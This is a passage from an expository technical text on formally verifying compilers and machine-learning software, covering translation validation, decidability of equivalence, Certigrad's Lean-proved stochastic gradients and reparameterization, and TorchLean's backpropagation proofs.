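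The factoring rule shows how this differs from proving the optimizer correct. Suppose an unproved optimizer turns w·a + w·b into w·(a + b). A validator can multiply out the brackets in both expressions and compare the results. Both become wa + wb, so it accepts the output without examining how the optimizer produced it. Now suppose the optimizer has the bug described above and turns w·a + v·b into w·(a + b). Multiplying out gives wa + vb and wa + wb, so the validator rejects the output. It still accepts the faulty optimizer's output for the first expression, because that output is correct. Trying to prove the optimizer correct would have exposed the bug before anyone used it, but the validator exposes it only when somebody compiles an expression that triggers it.

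Validators can also reject correct outputs. Suppose the optimizer correctly replaces exp(a)·exp(b) with exp(a + b). A validator that can only multiply out brackets cannot show that the two expressions are equal. Leroy advises that a validator should reject whatever it cannot establish, and says some rejections of correct outputs are unavoidable because equivalence is undecidable. Time also limits validators, since multiplying out a product of 20 sums, each with two different variables, produces about a million terms.

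Translation validation can handle loops, even endless ones. Pnueli and colleagues worked through a program in SIGNAL, a language for systems that react to a stream of inputs. The program reads a number, outputs it, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, so the inputs 3 and 5 lead to the outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The compiler turns it into an endless C loop. Partway through each round, the loop has updated only some of the C variables, so they don't all match those of the SIGNAL program, but they all match at a point near the end of the round. The validator proves that the two programs start in corresponding states and that each step of the C program preserves the correspondence. By induction, every run of the C program then corresponds to a possible run of the SIGNAL program.

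In general, finding the right correspondence takes human ingenuity. Pnueli and colleagues could automate the search because they knew the structure of their compiler's output. Each pass through the compiled program's loop sets the conditions, reads inputs, calculates outputs, writes them and updates stored values, in that order. They expected each compiler to need a validator tailored to it. Translation validation works in practice despite undecidability because the validator only has to handle pairs of programs in which a known procedure made one from the other.

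A validator can have bugs, but one can prove that it accepts only pairs of equivalent programs. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler combined with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, provided the combination reports an error whenever the validator rejects a pair. This saves effort if the validator is simpler than the compiler.

Register allocation is a good example. A processor has a few registers, its fastest storage slots, and a compiler has to assign a program's many variables to them. Two variables can share a register only if the program never needs both values at once. Finding a good assignment is a hard search problem, but checking one is easy, because the checker only has to confirm that each conflicting pair has different slots. In the version Leroy described, unproved code searched for the assignment, and a small checker, proved in Coq, examined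 it. If the check failed, CompCert stopped with an error. CompCert's documentation for version 3.16 (2025) lists 20 passes and marks only register allocation as using validation after the fact.

The same technique can cover steps that have no proof. AbsInt, the company that markets CompCert, describes one such tool, Valex, in *The structure of CompCert*. Valex translates the instructions in the executable file back into assembly language and compares them with the assembly code CompCert produced.

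### Certificates and restricted languages

A transformation can also justify its output with a certificate that another program checks. When the optimizer replaces exp(a)·exp(b) with exp(a + b), it can record which law it used and where. A checker that includes this law can confirm the step immediately, whereas the validator that only multiplied out brackets could not. The kernel of a proof assistant checks proofs in the same way.

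The best-known version for compilers is proof-carrying code. As Leroy describes it, the compiler delivers its output with a proof that the output has a desired property, such as never accessing memory it shouldn't. The recipient checks the proof and doesn't have to trust whoever produced the code. The property may be much weaker than equivalence, since memory-safe code can still compute the wrong gradient.

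The remaining option is to restrict the language until equivalence becomes decidable. A checker can then determine whether any two programs in the language are equivalent, though this may take a long time, and it gives no answer for programs outside the language.

| Approach | What the user has to trust | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the transformation once | The definitions of both languages, the kernel, and the tools that turn the proved transformation into a running program | Nobody finds a proof, or a change to the transformation breaks the old one |
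| Check each output | The definitions of both languages and the validator. If the validator has a proof, the kernel and the tools that run the validator replace trust in its design | The validator rejects a correct output or takes too long |
| Have the transformation emit a certificate | The certificate checker and the statement that the certificate proves | The transformation can't produce a certificate, or produces one too large to check |
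| Restrict the language | The decision procedure, and the match between the restricted language and the real program | The program doesn't fit the language, or the procedure takes too long |

None of the four will detect a rounding error if the definitions treat floating-point numbers as real numbers.

### Why computation graphs help

Computation graphs are a restricted language that machine-learning programmers already use. Because they have no loops, a graph with a thousand operations finishes after a thousand operations, whatever its input. No single graph can express program B, because B must run P for n steps and n has no upper limit. The training loop is outside the graph and runs it repeatedly, so a transformation that preserves every output of the graph also preserves the results of the loop.

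Whether equivalence is decidable depends on the operations in the graph. If the graph uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, every output is a polynomial in the inputs. Two polynomials agree at all real numbers exactly when they have the same coefficients, so a checker can always decide equivalence by multiplying out the brackets and comparing the results.

Alfred Tarski proved in 1930 that a much larger class of statements about real numbers is decidable. The statements may contain polynomial equations and inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and may begin with phrases like "for every x" or "there is an x". They can also express several operations that are not polynomials, such as y = max(0, x), which means that either x ≥ 0 and y = x, or x < 0 and y = 0.

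Such statements can also include preconditions. Consider a transformation that replaces max(0, c·x) with c·max(0, x), so that a later step can absorb the factor c. Tarski's procedure would confirm that the two expressions are equal for every x and every c ≥ 0. Without the precondition c ≥ 0, it would show that they are not always equal. For example, when c = −1 and x = 1, the first expression is 0 and the second is −1. But decision procedures of this kind can become impractically slow as the number of variables grows, and a neural network can have billions.

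Tarski's theorem does not cover graphs that use certain other common functions. In 1968 Daniel Richardson considered expressions built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π, the natural logarithm of 2, and the exponential, sine and absolute-value functions. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. B. F. Caviness later observed that the result still holds without the exponential function and the logarithm, and Laczkovich (2003), in *The removal of π from some undecidable problems involving elementary functions*, showed that π is unnecessary too.

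Sine causes trouble because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. A formula with sine can therefore express statements about whole numbers, even though its variables range over all real numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution.

Richardson's theorem applies directly to loop-free graphs. Laczkovich showed that no procedure can decide, for every expression f built from x and whole numbers using addition, multiplication and sine, whether f is positive for some x. Since max(0, f) is zero everywhere exactly when f is never positive, no checker can decide, for all graphs that use these operations and a single max(0, x), whether the graph is equivalent to one that always returns 0.

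The exponential function, which is more common in neural networks, seems less troublesome. Tarski asked whether his theorem would still hold if this function were added. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it would if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about exponentials of complex numbers, is true.

A checker can often avoid these difficulties by treating a function's output as an unknown number. To confirm that sin(u)·y + sin(u)·z equals sin(u)·(y + z), it can write s for sin(u) and compare two polynomials, because the equation holds whatever s is. This method cannot confirm that sin²(u) + cos²(u) equals 1, because if c stands for cos(u), s² + c² is not 1 for every s and c. An engineer who needs that rewrite can prove the identity once, for all u, and add it to the checker's rules.

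## Certigrad: gradients proved correct

Many models draw random numbers while computing their loss. Ordinary backpropagation can give wrong gradients for such models, and a mistake in the corrected method may only shift the average of a noisy output. Selsam and colleagues point out that a programmer may need to write a special statistical test to detect this. They designed Certigrad for this harder case and wrote it in Lean, together with a proof that its gradients are correct on average.

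### Graphs with random nodes

A stochastic computation graph is a computation graph in which some nodes draw random numbers. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) allows three kinds of node. Input nodes hold values from outside the graph, such as parameters and data. Deterministic nodes compute a fixed function of the nodes that feed into them. Stochastic nodes draw a value from a probability distribution, which may depend on the nodes that feed into them. In Certigrad, the final nodes of the graph hold costs, and the loss is the expected value of their sum, meaning its average over all possible draws, weighted by probability.

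A very small example has one parameter θ and one random number z, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean θ and variance 1. The cost is z², and the loss is the average cost. The average of z² is the square of z's mean plus its variance, so the loss is θ² + 1 and its gradient is 2θ.

Realistic models seldom have such a formula. Selsam and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, in which a network called the encoder turns an image into the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The program draws a list of numbers, called a code, from that distribution, and a second network, the decoder, is trained to rebuild the image from the code. The loss is an average over all the codes the program might have drawn, and this average is an integral that nobody can compute exactly.

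The program therefore estimates the gradient from the codes it draws. An estimate is unbiased if its average over all possible draws equals the true gradient. A single unbiased estimate may be far off, but the errors tend to cancel over many training steps. The errors of a biased estimate keep pushing the parameters in the same wrong direction.

Ordinary backpropagation is biased in the small example. Suppose the program draws z = 1.7. If it treats this number as a constant, the cost of 2.89 doesn't depend on θ, and the gradient comes out as zero. But raising θ makes larger values of z more likely. To account for this, Schulman and colleagues add together two quantities:

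- the ordinary derivative of the costs along any path from the parameter that does not pass through a random node;
- for each random node that the parameter reaches without passing through another random node, the rate at which the logarithm of the drawn value's probability changes with the parameter, multiplied by the sum of the costs that the node influences.

For a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, the rate in the second item is z − θ.

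Some graphs need both the ordinary derivative and the random node's contribution. If the cost is θ·z instead of z², its average is θ², so the true gradient is again 2θ. The ordinary derivative is z, and the random node contributes (z − θ)·θz. Each averages θ, so a program that left out either one would return half the correct gradient on average. The parameter would still move in the right direction, so this would be another silent bug.

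According to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), researchers who use stochastic graphs don't have to write custom gradient code for each new model. Such a general procedure is worth proving correct, because one mistake in it could affect every model that uses it.

### The specification

Certigrad's main theorem is about its backpropagation procedure, bprop. In the simplified form that Selsam and colleagues present, with a single parameter, it is

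E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)]

where g is the graph, X stands for the values that its nodes take in one run, cost adds up the final nodes, and E is the expected value. In words, the average of the sampled gradients equals the true gradient of the expected loss. Certigrad itself handles many parameters at once, and its nodes can hold arrays of numbers of any shape.

The equation doesn't include details of how bprop works, such as logarithms of probabilities or the order in which the program visits the nodes. A reader still has to check the definitions behind the symbols. If the definition of cost skipped one of the final nodes, for example, there could be a valid proof that Certigrad computes the gradient of the wrong loss. The full theorem also has four preconditions, which Selsam and colleagues discovered only during the proof.

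Selsam and colleagues considered the equation clear enough for a mathematician, but they had to state it more precisely in Lean. Informal notation for gradients is often ambiguous. If f(u) = u² and g(θ) = 3θ, then ∇f(g(θ)) could mean the derivative of f at the point 3θ, which is 6θ, or the derivative of the combined function 9θ², which is 18θ. In Lean, the user has to give the gradient operator a function and a point, so only one reading is possible. They had to write their own libraries for gradients, integrals and probability before they could state the theorem.

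### One object as mathematics and as a program

The left side of the equation is an expected value, which for a normal distribution is an integral. The running program only draws numbers from the distribution and never computes the integral. If the developers had defined the distribution and the sampler separately, a proof about the distribution might not have applied to the sampler.

Certigrad avoids this by using one kind of object for both purposes. The object describes a procedure that may mix random draws with ordinary computation. A programmer can build it in three ways, each with one rule for calculating the expected value of any function f of the result and another for running the procedure.

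| Construction | Expected value of f | What happens when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from a basic distribution | The integral of the probability density times f | The distribution's sampling code returns a number |
| Return a fixed value x | f(x) | It returns x |
| Do one procedure, then a second that uses its result | The average, over results of the first, of the second's expected value of f | It runs the first and passes the result to the second |

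The rules for expected values turn the procedure "draw z from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, then return z²" into the integral of z² times the normal density, which equals θ² + 1. The rules for running the procedure turn it into a program that takes a random number generator and returns a number, such as 2.89, along with the generator's new state. The program has to return the new state for the next draw to use, because functions in Lean can't change anything outside themselves.

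Selsam and colleagues proved their theorems about expected values, but the program they ran uses samplers. The link between the two depends on the rules in the table, which are short enough to inspect, and on the basic distributions. Each basic distribution pairs a density with sampling code, and Certigrad includes no proof that the two match. If someone paired the normal density with code that always returned 0, every theorem would still hold, but the program would compute wrong gradients.

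Selsam and colleagues say they could have built every distribution from uniform random numbers, but to save time they treated familiar ones such as the normal distribution as basic. Proving a sampler correct can require substantial mathematics. SampCert, a later system for protecting private data, includes samplers proved correct for whole-number versions of the normal and Laplace distributions. Those proofs use Fourier analysis and belong to a project with more than 12,000 lines of proof, according to slides by the developers of Lean (2026).

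Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization*, raise a different objection to this style. The style turns a program into nested integrals, which Lean can't simplify by calculation and which, in their experience, look unfamiliar to machine-learning experts. They prefer to treat a random program as an ordinary function of random numbers drawn in advance. They accept that their approach may make large programs with complicated loops harder to understand, and suggest using it for the gradient calculation inside a training loop and nested integrals for the loop itself.

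### Writing the program during the proof

Selsam and colleagues began the proof as soon as they had drafted the specification, before they had written the program. They started with a placeholder that returned zero for every graph, and used the goals that Lean displayed to decide what to write. When the proof seemed to need induction over some data structure, they made the program recurse over that structure. When a goal required a value with a particular average, they worked backwards to find one.

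The treatment of a random node shows how working backwards can produce code. Suppose the node draws z from a probability density p that depends on θ, and the resulting cost is f(z).

1. The program has to return something whose average is the rate at which ∫ p·f(z) dz changes with θ.
2. If the derivative can move inside the integral, this rate is ∫ (∂p/∂θ)·f(z) dz.
3. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∂p/∂θ equals p·∂(log p)/∂θ. The integral becomes ∫ p·f(z)·∂(log p)/∂θ dz.
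4. An integral weighted by p is an average over draws of z, so the program can return f(z)·∂(log p)/∂θ.

Schulman and colleagues derive their formula for random nodes in the same way. The second step is not always valid, which led to one of the preconditions.

This process produced the simplest possible version, which computed the gradient for one parameter at a time and stored no intermediate results. That can be extremely slow. Suppose a graph has a chain of 30 nodes, each of which multiplies the previous node by itself. The gradient can pass back through either factor at each node, so a program that stores nothing may follow 2³⁰ (about a billion) paths, while one that saves each node's result needs only 30 steps.

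Selsam and colleagues then wrote a faster version, which saved its results and handled many parameters together, and proved it equivalent to the simple one. They had already proved that the simple version met the specification, so the faster one met it too. The new proof only had to show that the two programs returned the same output, without repeating the reasoning about probability.

This time Selsam and colleagues wrote the code before starting the proof. They describe the code as simple and short, but it contained two errors, one conceptual and one syntactic. Trying to prove the code correct exposed both errors and made clear how to fix them. They give no further details, so readers cannot tell whether ordinary tests would have found the errors as quickly.

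### Preconditions and repaired axioms

The equation in the specification fails for some graphs, so the theorem had to exclude them. The final version has four preconditions.

| Precondition | What it requires | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The graph is well formed | Among other things, every node has a unique identifier and every final node holds a single number | Two nodes share an identifier, so the program may confuse their values |
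| Gradients exist | Certain nodes, which depend on the structure of the graph, are differentiable whatever the random draws turn out to be | A parameter reaches a cost directly through a function that jumps |
| Integrals exist | Every function that the theorem integrates has a finite integral | The cost is exp(z²), where z has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average cost is infinite |
| Differentiation under the integral is allowed | Taking the gradient of each integral gives the same result as integrating the gradient | The two orders give different answers |

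The requirement that gradients exist applies only to some nodes. Suppose the cost is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and z is normal with mean θ and variance 1. The cost jumps at z = 0, but the loss is the probability that z is positive, which changes smoothly with θ and has a gradient of about 0.40 at θ = 0. The estimate for a random node multiplies the cost by z − θ and never differentiates the cost, so its average is the correct gradient. Schulman and colleagues had already stated a similar requirement, and Certigrad uses a more general version.

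Differentiation under the integral can fail even when all the gradients and integrals exist. For example, the integral of θ³·exp(−θ²x) over x from 0 to infinity equals θ, so its gradient is 1 everywhere. But at θ = 0, the expression inside the integral has a gradient of 0 for every x, and integrating those zeros gives 0. A program that differentiated under the integral would return 0 there instead of 1.

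Selsam and colleagues discovered while proving the simple version that the graph must be well-formed and the gradients must exist. They missed the two requirements about integrals because they had deliberately left out the conditions under which the rules for integrals hold, to keep the first draft simple. This made their axioms false, so in principle they could have proved anything. They judged that a developer who wasn't trying to cheat was extremely unlikely to exploit the gap by accident.

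They finished the main proof using these axioms, before proving most of the smaller results it relied on. Those results turned out to be true, apart from a few missing preconditions. When they later corrected the axioms, they had to add the two preconditions about integrals to the theorem but didn't have to change any code.

Selsam and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they had removed every bug early in the process. They conclude that developers could get many of the benefits with relatively little effort by leaving some theorems unproved, using axioms that omit certain conditions, or specifying only some aspects of a program's behavior. Certigrad is only one example in support of this. Selsam and colleagues also had to complete the proof to learn that the unfinished one had missed no bugs in the code.

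The corrected axioms are still assumptions. Tristan and colleagues instead built their proofs on Lean's mathematical library, which already contained the theory of integration, and added about 2,500 lines to cover probability. This takes more work, but it guards against conditions that experts overlook. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, give an example from a standard result about how much data a simple classifier needs. The proofs in two textbooks choose an interval that contains exactly a given probability, such as a quarter. If the data consist of zeros and ones in equal proportion, an interval that ends at 0.5 contains either half the probability or none, so it can't contain exactly a quarter. The textbook result is true and the proof can be repaired. But if somebody had assumed as an axiom that such an interval always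 exists, the kernel would have accepted it.

Certigrad's theorem applies to a model only if the model meets all four preconditions. Selsam and colleagues note that some of these are undecidable in general, but that most machine-learning models satisfy them for simple reasons. They wrote a program that searches for a proof that a given model meets the preconditions, and it found one for their variational autoencoder. This also shows that at least one model meets the preconditions, so the main theorem is not vacuously true.

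### Replacing a random estimate with a formula

Certigrad also includes two program transformations that rewrite a graph before training. Researchers often start with a model that is easy to understand but has very noisy gradient estimates, then use algebra to derive a less noisy one with the same expected loss. Selsam and colleagues proved that each transformation never changes the expected loss.

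The loss of a variational autoencoder includes a penalty called the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The penalty is the average of log q(z) − log p(z), where q is the encoder's density and p is the standard normal density. A simple program estimates this average from the codes it draws, and one of Certigrad's transformations replaces the estimate with an exact formula.

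The algebra behind the formula includes the average of log p(x), which is −½(σ² + μ² + log 2π). Selsam and colleagues imagine a programmer who writes −μ² instead of +μ². With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the correct value is about −3.42 and the faulty one is about +0.58. The faulty value is impossible because log p(x) is never greater than about −0.92, its value at the top of the bell curve, so its average can't be either. But a programmer might never see this value on its own, because the pipeline adds it to other parts of the loss.

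The full penalty is ½(σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²), which equals 2 in this example. The sign error changes it to −2, although a KL divergence can never be negative. The error could seriously affect training because it makes the penalty fall, rather than grow, as μ moves away from 0. Training then pushes the mean further out instead of pulling it back.

The correct formula also removes noise. With the same mean and standard deviation, it always gives exactly 2, while the estimate from a single draw is 2z − 2. That estimate also averages 2, but its variance is 4, and about one draw in six gives a negative number.

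### Moving the parameter out of the random node

The other transformation, reparameterization, changes how the program draws a random number without changing its distribution. Tristan and colleagues give the example of a number X with mean 3 and variance 4. A program can draw Z from a standard normal distribution and set X = 2Z + 3 instead of drawing X directly. Certigrad does the same in a graph by replacing one random node with three nodes that draw a standard normal number, scale it and shift it. The parameters then affect only the scaling and shifting, so ordinary backpropagation can compute gradients for them.

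The small example with cost z² shows the benefit. The original graph draws z directly and uses the estimate z²(z − θ), known as the score-function estimate. The new graph draws ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = θ + ε. The cost is then (θ + ε)², and its derivative is 2(θ + ε), or 2z. For θ = 1, where the true gradient is 2, five possible draws give these results:

| ε | z | Score-function estimate | Reparameterized estimate |
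|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 6 |

Both estimates average 2θ. The reparameterized estimate does because ε averages 0. Multiplying out the score-function estimate gives θ²ε + 2θε² + ε³. The averages of ε and ε³ are 0 and the average of ε² is 1, so this estimate also averages 2θ.

At θ = 1, the variance is 30 for the score-function estimate and 4 for the reparameterized one. To reduce the typical error of the average to 0.1, a program would need about 3,000 draws with the first method and 400 with the second. The gap grows with θ, and at θ = 10 the score-function estimate has a variance of 11,415, while the reparameterized estimate's variance is still 4.

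Schulman and colleagues report that the score-function estimate usually has higher variance when both methods apply, and that its variance increases with the number of random values. As a partial remedy, they describe subtracting a constant, such as the average cost, from the cost before multiplying. In the example at θ = 1, the average cost is 2, and subtracting it lowers the variance from 30 to 18 without changing the average of the estimate.

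Reparameterization is not always possible. If the cost is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise, θ + ε goes into a function that is flat except at its jump. Its derivative is 0 for almost every draw, so the estimate averages 0 instead of the correct 0.40 at θ = 0. Certigrad's preconditions exclude the rewritten graph because a parameter now reaches the jump without passing through a random node.

Certigrad's main theorem guarantees that an estimate is correct on average, but it does not limit the estimate's variance. The original, reparameterized and adjusted estimates for the cost z² all meet the specification. So would an estimate that added 1,000·(z − θ) to any of them, because the added term averages zero. That estimate would have a variance of more than a million and be almost useless for training. Selsam and colleagues proved that their transformations preserve the expected loss, but not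 that they reduce the variance. A specification that also limited the variance would exclude such a noisy estimate, but it would be longer and harder to prove.

Selsam and colleagues applied both transformations to a simple variational autoencoder and obtained the gradient estimate that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published when they introduced this kind of model. A Certigrad user can therefore write the simple model and automatically get the more efficient one, with a proof that the two have the same expected loss.

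### Training a model

Selsam and colleagues then tested whether Certigrad was fast enough to use. They trained a variational autoencoder with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images, using both Certigrad and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Both systems used two CPU cores and the Adam update rule. The loss fell at the same rate in both, but Certigrad took 7% longer per epoch, or pass through the training data.

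The proofs add nothing to the running time, because the kernel checks them during development. Certigrad spends most of its running time multiplying matrices, for which it uses Eigen, an optimized C++ linear-algebra library. The small difference in speed therefore shows that proved code can call fast unproved code without much delay. It leaves open how fast proved matrix multiplication would be, and how Certigrad would perform on the graphics processors that train large models.

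The matching loss curves are some evidence that the parts without proofs, such as the normal sampler and the connection to Eigen, have no severe errors, since a severe error would probably have made Certigrad train worse than TensorFlow. A subtler error might not have visibly changed the curves.

### What remained outside the proof

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the running program uses floating-point numbers. The theorem also assumes that Eigen's operations give the same results as the ones in the proof. Selsam and colleagues connected Eigen to Lean with a small amount of C++, which nobody proved correct either. That code could have swapped the rows and columns of a square matrix, a bug Amazon's engineers found in the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b, and every theorem would still have been valid.

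The theorems cover the gradients and the transformations of the graph, but not the rest of training. A program that added the gradient to the parameters instead of subtracting it would violate none of them. Correct gradients and a correct update rule still don't guarantee that training converges. In the example with loss θ² + 1, the exact gradient is 2θ, so a learning rate of 1.1 changes θ to θ − 2.2θ, or −1.2θ, at each step. Starting from 1, the parameter moves to −1.2, 1.44 and then −1.73, getting further each time from the best value, 0.

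Selsam and colleagues write that proving exposes all implementation errors, because any error would make the proof fail. This is true of errors that violate the specification, if the axioms and the kernel are sound. The proof doesn't rule out excessive noise, a bad learning rate or a faulty sampler.

Certigrad is also a single case study, carried out by the people who proposed the method. They were skilled users of Lean and discussed the work with its creator, Leonardo de Moura. They did not have another team build the same system with conventional tests, so the study can't show how many bugs the proof caught that testing would have missed. Two errors in one piece of code are too few to estimate how often proofs find errors.

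The study gives much stronger evidence that such a proof is possible, since one example is enough to show that. The code and proofs are public, so anyone can check them. Other groups have since pursued similar goals. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) proves backpropagation correct in Lean for graphs without random nodes. The University of Edinburgh's IsaGrad paper, presented at LogicNN FLOC 2026, announces work in progress on verified gradients in another proof assistant.

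## Later learning systems with machine-checked proofs

Many networks draw no random numbers while computing their loss, so proofs about their gradients do not need the integrals in Certigrad's proofs. TorchLean, which George and colleagues built in the current version of Lean, handles this simpler case for a much wider range of operations, including the convolutions used in image models and the attention used in language models. It takes the rules for derivatives from Lean's mathematical library, where they are theorems, whereas Certigrad assumed them as axioms. TorchLean's interface imitates PyTorch's, so a programmer stacks layers, chooses a loss and an update rule, and runs a training loop.

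### Shapes and a shared graph

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions, and its shape is the list of the dimensions' sizes. PyTorch checks shapes only while the program runs. If two shapes don't match, the program may crash, or PyTorch may silently repeat one tensor to fit the other. Suppose a network returns a 32-by-32 table of scores, and the programmer means to add 32 numbers, one to each row. If PyTorch instead adds one to each column, the result still has the expected shape and PyTorch reports no error.

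In TorchLean, a tensor's shape is part of its type, the label Lean uses to decide whether an expression makes sense before running it. A layer that turns 2 numbers into 8 can feed a layer that expects 8, but Lean rejects a program that connects it to a layer that expects 9. If a tensor must be repeated to fit another, the programmer has to write that operation explicitly. Types catch only mistakes that change a shape, so the swapped rows and columns in gpt-oss-20b's square matrices would also have passed this check.

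TorchLean's other main design choice is to use one computation graph for running a network, differentiating it and verifying it. Researchers often train a network in one program and convert it to another format for verification, and the conversion can change what the network computes. Some converters, for example, record the operations of a single run and so miss a branch that the program takes on other inputs. A proof about the converted network may not apply to the original. Each node in TorchLean's graph holds the name of an operation, its inputs and its output shape. The same graph can run on exact real numbers for proofs, rounded numbers for execution, or intervals for bounding the outputs.

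Users can build the graph in eager mode, which performs each operation immediately and records it, or in compiled mode, which constructs the graph in advance. George and colleagues proved that every eager run corresponds to a graph with the same values and gradients. Their proof that compiled mode preserves a program's meaning so far covers only a restricted set of programs.

### Backpropagation as an adjoint

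The derivative of a graph at a point is a table of rates, with a row for each output and a column for each input. The adjoint is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. TorchLean's main theorem is

backprop(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

where G is the graph, x its inputs, DG(x) the table of rates at x, and ᵀ the exchange of rows and columns. The seed s is a list of weights, one for each output, that selects the combination of outputs to differentiate. If the only output is a loss, the seed 1 gives the ordinary gradient.

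A graph with two nodes shows what the theorem requires. The first node turns the inputs x₁ and x₂ into u₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and u₂ = 3x₂. The second node squares u₁ and u₂.

1. At x = (1, 2), the first node returns (5, 6) and the second returns (25, 36).
2. Small changes a and b in the inputs change u₁ by a + 2b and u₂ by 3b. Squaring multiplies these changes by 2u₁ = 10 and 2u₂ = 12. The table of rates therefore has the rows (10, 20) and (0, 36).
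3. Backpropagation starts from the seed (1, 1), which selects the sum of the outputs. The squaring node multiplies the two weights by 10 and 12.
4. The first node has its own table, with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3). Exchanging rows and columns gives (1, 0) and (2, 3), so x₁ receives 1·10 + 0·12 = 10 and x₂ receives 2·10 + 3·12 = 56.
5. The theorem predicts the same answer. The full table with its rows and columns exchanged has the rows (10, 0) and (20, 36), and applying it to the seed (1, 1) gives 10 and 56.

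If the programmer forgot the exchange in step 4, the program would return 34 and 36. It would still type-check, because the table is square, but the proof for that operation would fail.

The theorem holds for any well-typed graph in which each operation comes with a proof that its rule for carrying small changes forward matches its derivative and that its backward rule matches the derivative's adjoint. The proof is by induction on the number of nodes. Adding a node composes the graph with one more function, so by the chain rule the new table of rates is a product of the old table and the node's own. Exchanging the rows and columns of a product reverses the order of its factors, which is why backpropagation visits the nodes in reverse. If several nodes use the same value, backpropagation adds their contributions. Someone who adds an operation to TorchLean therefore has to prove only that the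 operation's own two rules are correct, and the theorem then covers every graph that uses it.

George and colleagues split the proof into an algebraic stage and a calculus stage. The algebraic stage shows that carrying changes forward and then weighting the outputs gives the same number as carrying the weights back and applying them to the changes. In the example, both give 10a + 56b. They state this for any number system with the right operations and list floating-point numbers as an example, but exact equality can't hold for floating-point numbers. For an operation that only multiplies by w, the two sides are (w·a)·s and a·(w·s). If w and a are 10³⁰ and s is 10⁻³⁰, the first side overflows in 32-bit arithmetic, while the second is about 10³⁰. The full theorem about derivatives is explicitly about real numbers.

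According to TorchLean's current guide, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, every built-in operation with a fixed number of inputs now has a proved gradient, for 166 inputs in total. Lean registers a proof only if it compares the stored backward rule with a derivative, which excludes empty statements such as "backward = backward". Programmers who write their own backward rule can ask Lean to prove it correct with one command. If the rule is wrong, the command fails and displays the equations it couldn't prove. The guide's example is softplus, whose faulty gradient took Certigrad's developers several commands to expose.

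### Points with no derivative

The function max(0, x), known as ReLU, has no derivative at 0, so it can't meet the local condition there. For such operations, George and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that holds at a particular input if no ReLU in the graph receives exactly 0. Similar preconditions exclude division by zero and ties between the arguments of a maximum. TorchLean still returns a fixed number at these points so that programs can run, but George and colleagues don't claim that it is a derivative.

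The choice of this number can matter even if the whole function has a derivative. Let R(x) = max(0, x). Then R(x) − R(−x) equals x for every x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere. If a library uses c as the slope of R at 0, backpropagation returns 2c for this function at x = 0, which is correct only when c = ½. PyTorch uses c = 0, so it returns 0. R(R(x)) − R(−x) also equals x, but backpropagation returns c² + c for it at x = 0, which is ¾ when c = ½, so no single c is right for both functions.

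Lee, Yu and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for a broad class of functions used in deep learning, such errors occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume, just as a line in a plane has zero area. A real number drawn at random from an interval would almost never land in such a set. But computers can represent only finitely many numbers, and these also have zero total volume, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an error on every input a computer can use.

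Lee, Park and Aiken addressed this in 2023 by studying networks whose parameters are machine numbers. They proved that if the network has bias parameters, which are adjustable constants added inside its layers, backpropagation gives the correct derivative with respect to the parameters wherever one exists. Adding biases to the example above, which has none, gives R(x + b) − R(−x + d). At x = b = d = 0 this function has a corner in both b and d, so its derivative with respect to them does not exist there.

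### What is proved, checked and assumed

George and colleagues distinguish theorems, checks and boundaries. In a check, a program written in Lean examines a particular result. At a boundary, they rely on outside software and state the assumption.

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation on graphs of supported operations | Proved over the real numbers |
| Translation of programs into graphs | Proved for a restricted set of programs |
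| Bounds on a network's outputs | Proved for some operations |
| Results from outside solvers | A Lean program checks the bounds a solver returns, so users don't have to trust its search |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Two definitions inside Lean provably agree when results are finite |
| GPU code and the processor's own arithmetic | Assumed to match the definitions, with tests as evidence |

The TorchLean paper's theorem about FlashAttention proves less than its name might suggest. FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks to reduce memory traffic on a GPU. The theorem states that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention, but the paper's formal version of FlashAttention ignores the block sizes and is defined as ordinary attention. The equality is therefore true by definition and establishes nothing about GPU code, as George and colleagues acknowledge. TorchLean has since gained a more substantial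 theorem, which bounds the rounding error of the block-by-block calculation.

PyTorch users can also add a line to an existing model to have TorchLean capture its graph and check the graph's structure and types. PyTorch still runs the model and computes the gradients with its own code, so the backpropagation theorem doesn't apply to those gradients. According to TorchLean's guide, these checks also don't prove that the graph matches the Python program.

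### Test cases

The paper's main test uses 30 problems in the format of an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. Each problem is to determine whether a small digit classifier can behave incorrectly for any input in a given region. The simplest method computes an interval for every value in the graph. It is fast but ignores how values are related, so if x lies between −1 and 1, it can only bound x − x between −2 and 2. CROWN, another method, tracks linear expressions in the inputs instead, so it can determine that x − x is 0.

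| Method | Where it ran | Problems shown safe, of 30 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 | 6.05 |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 |
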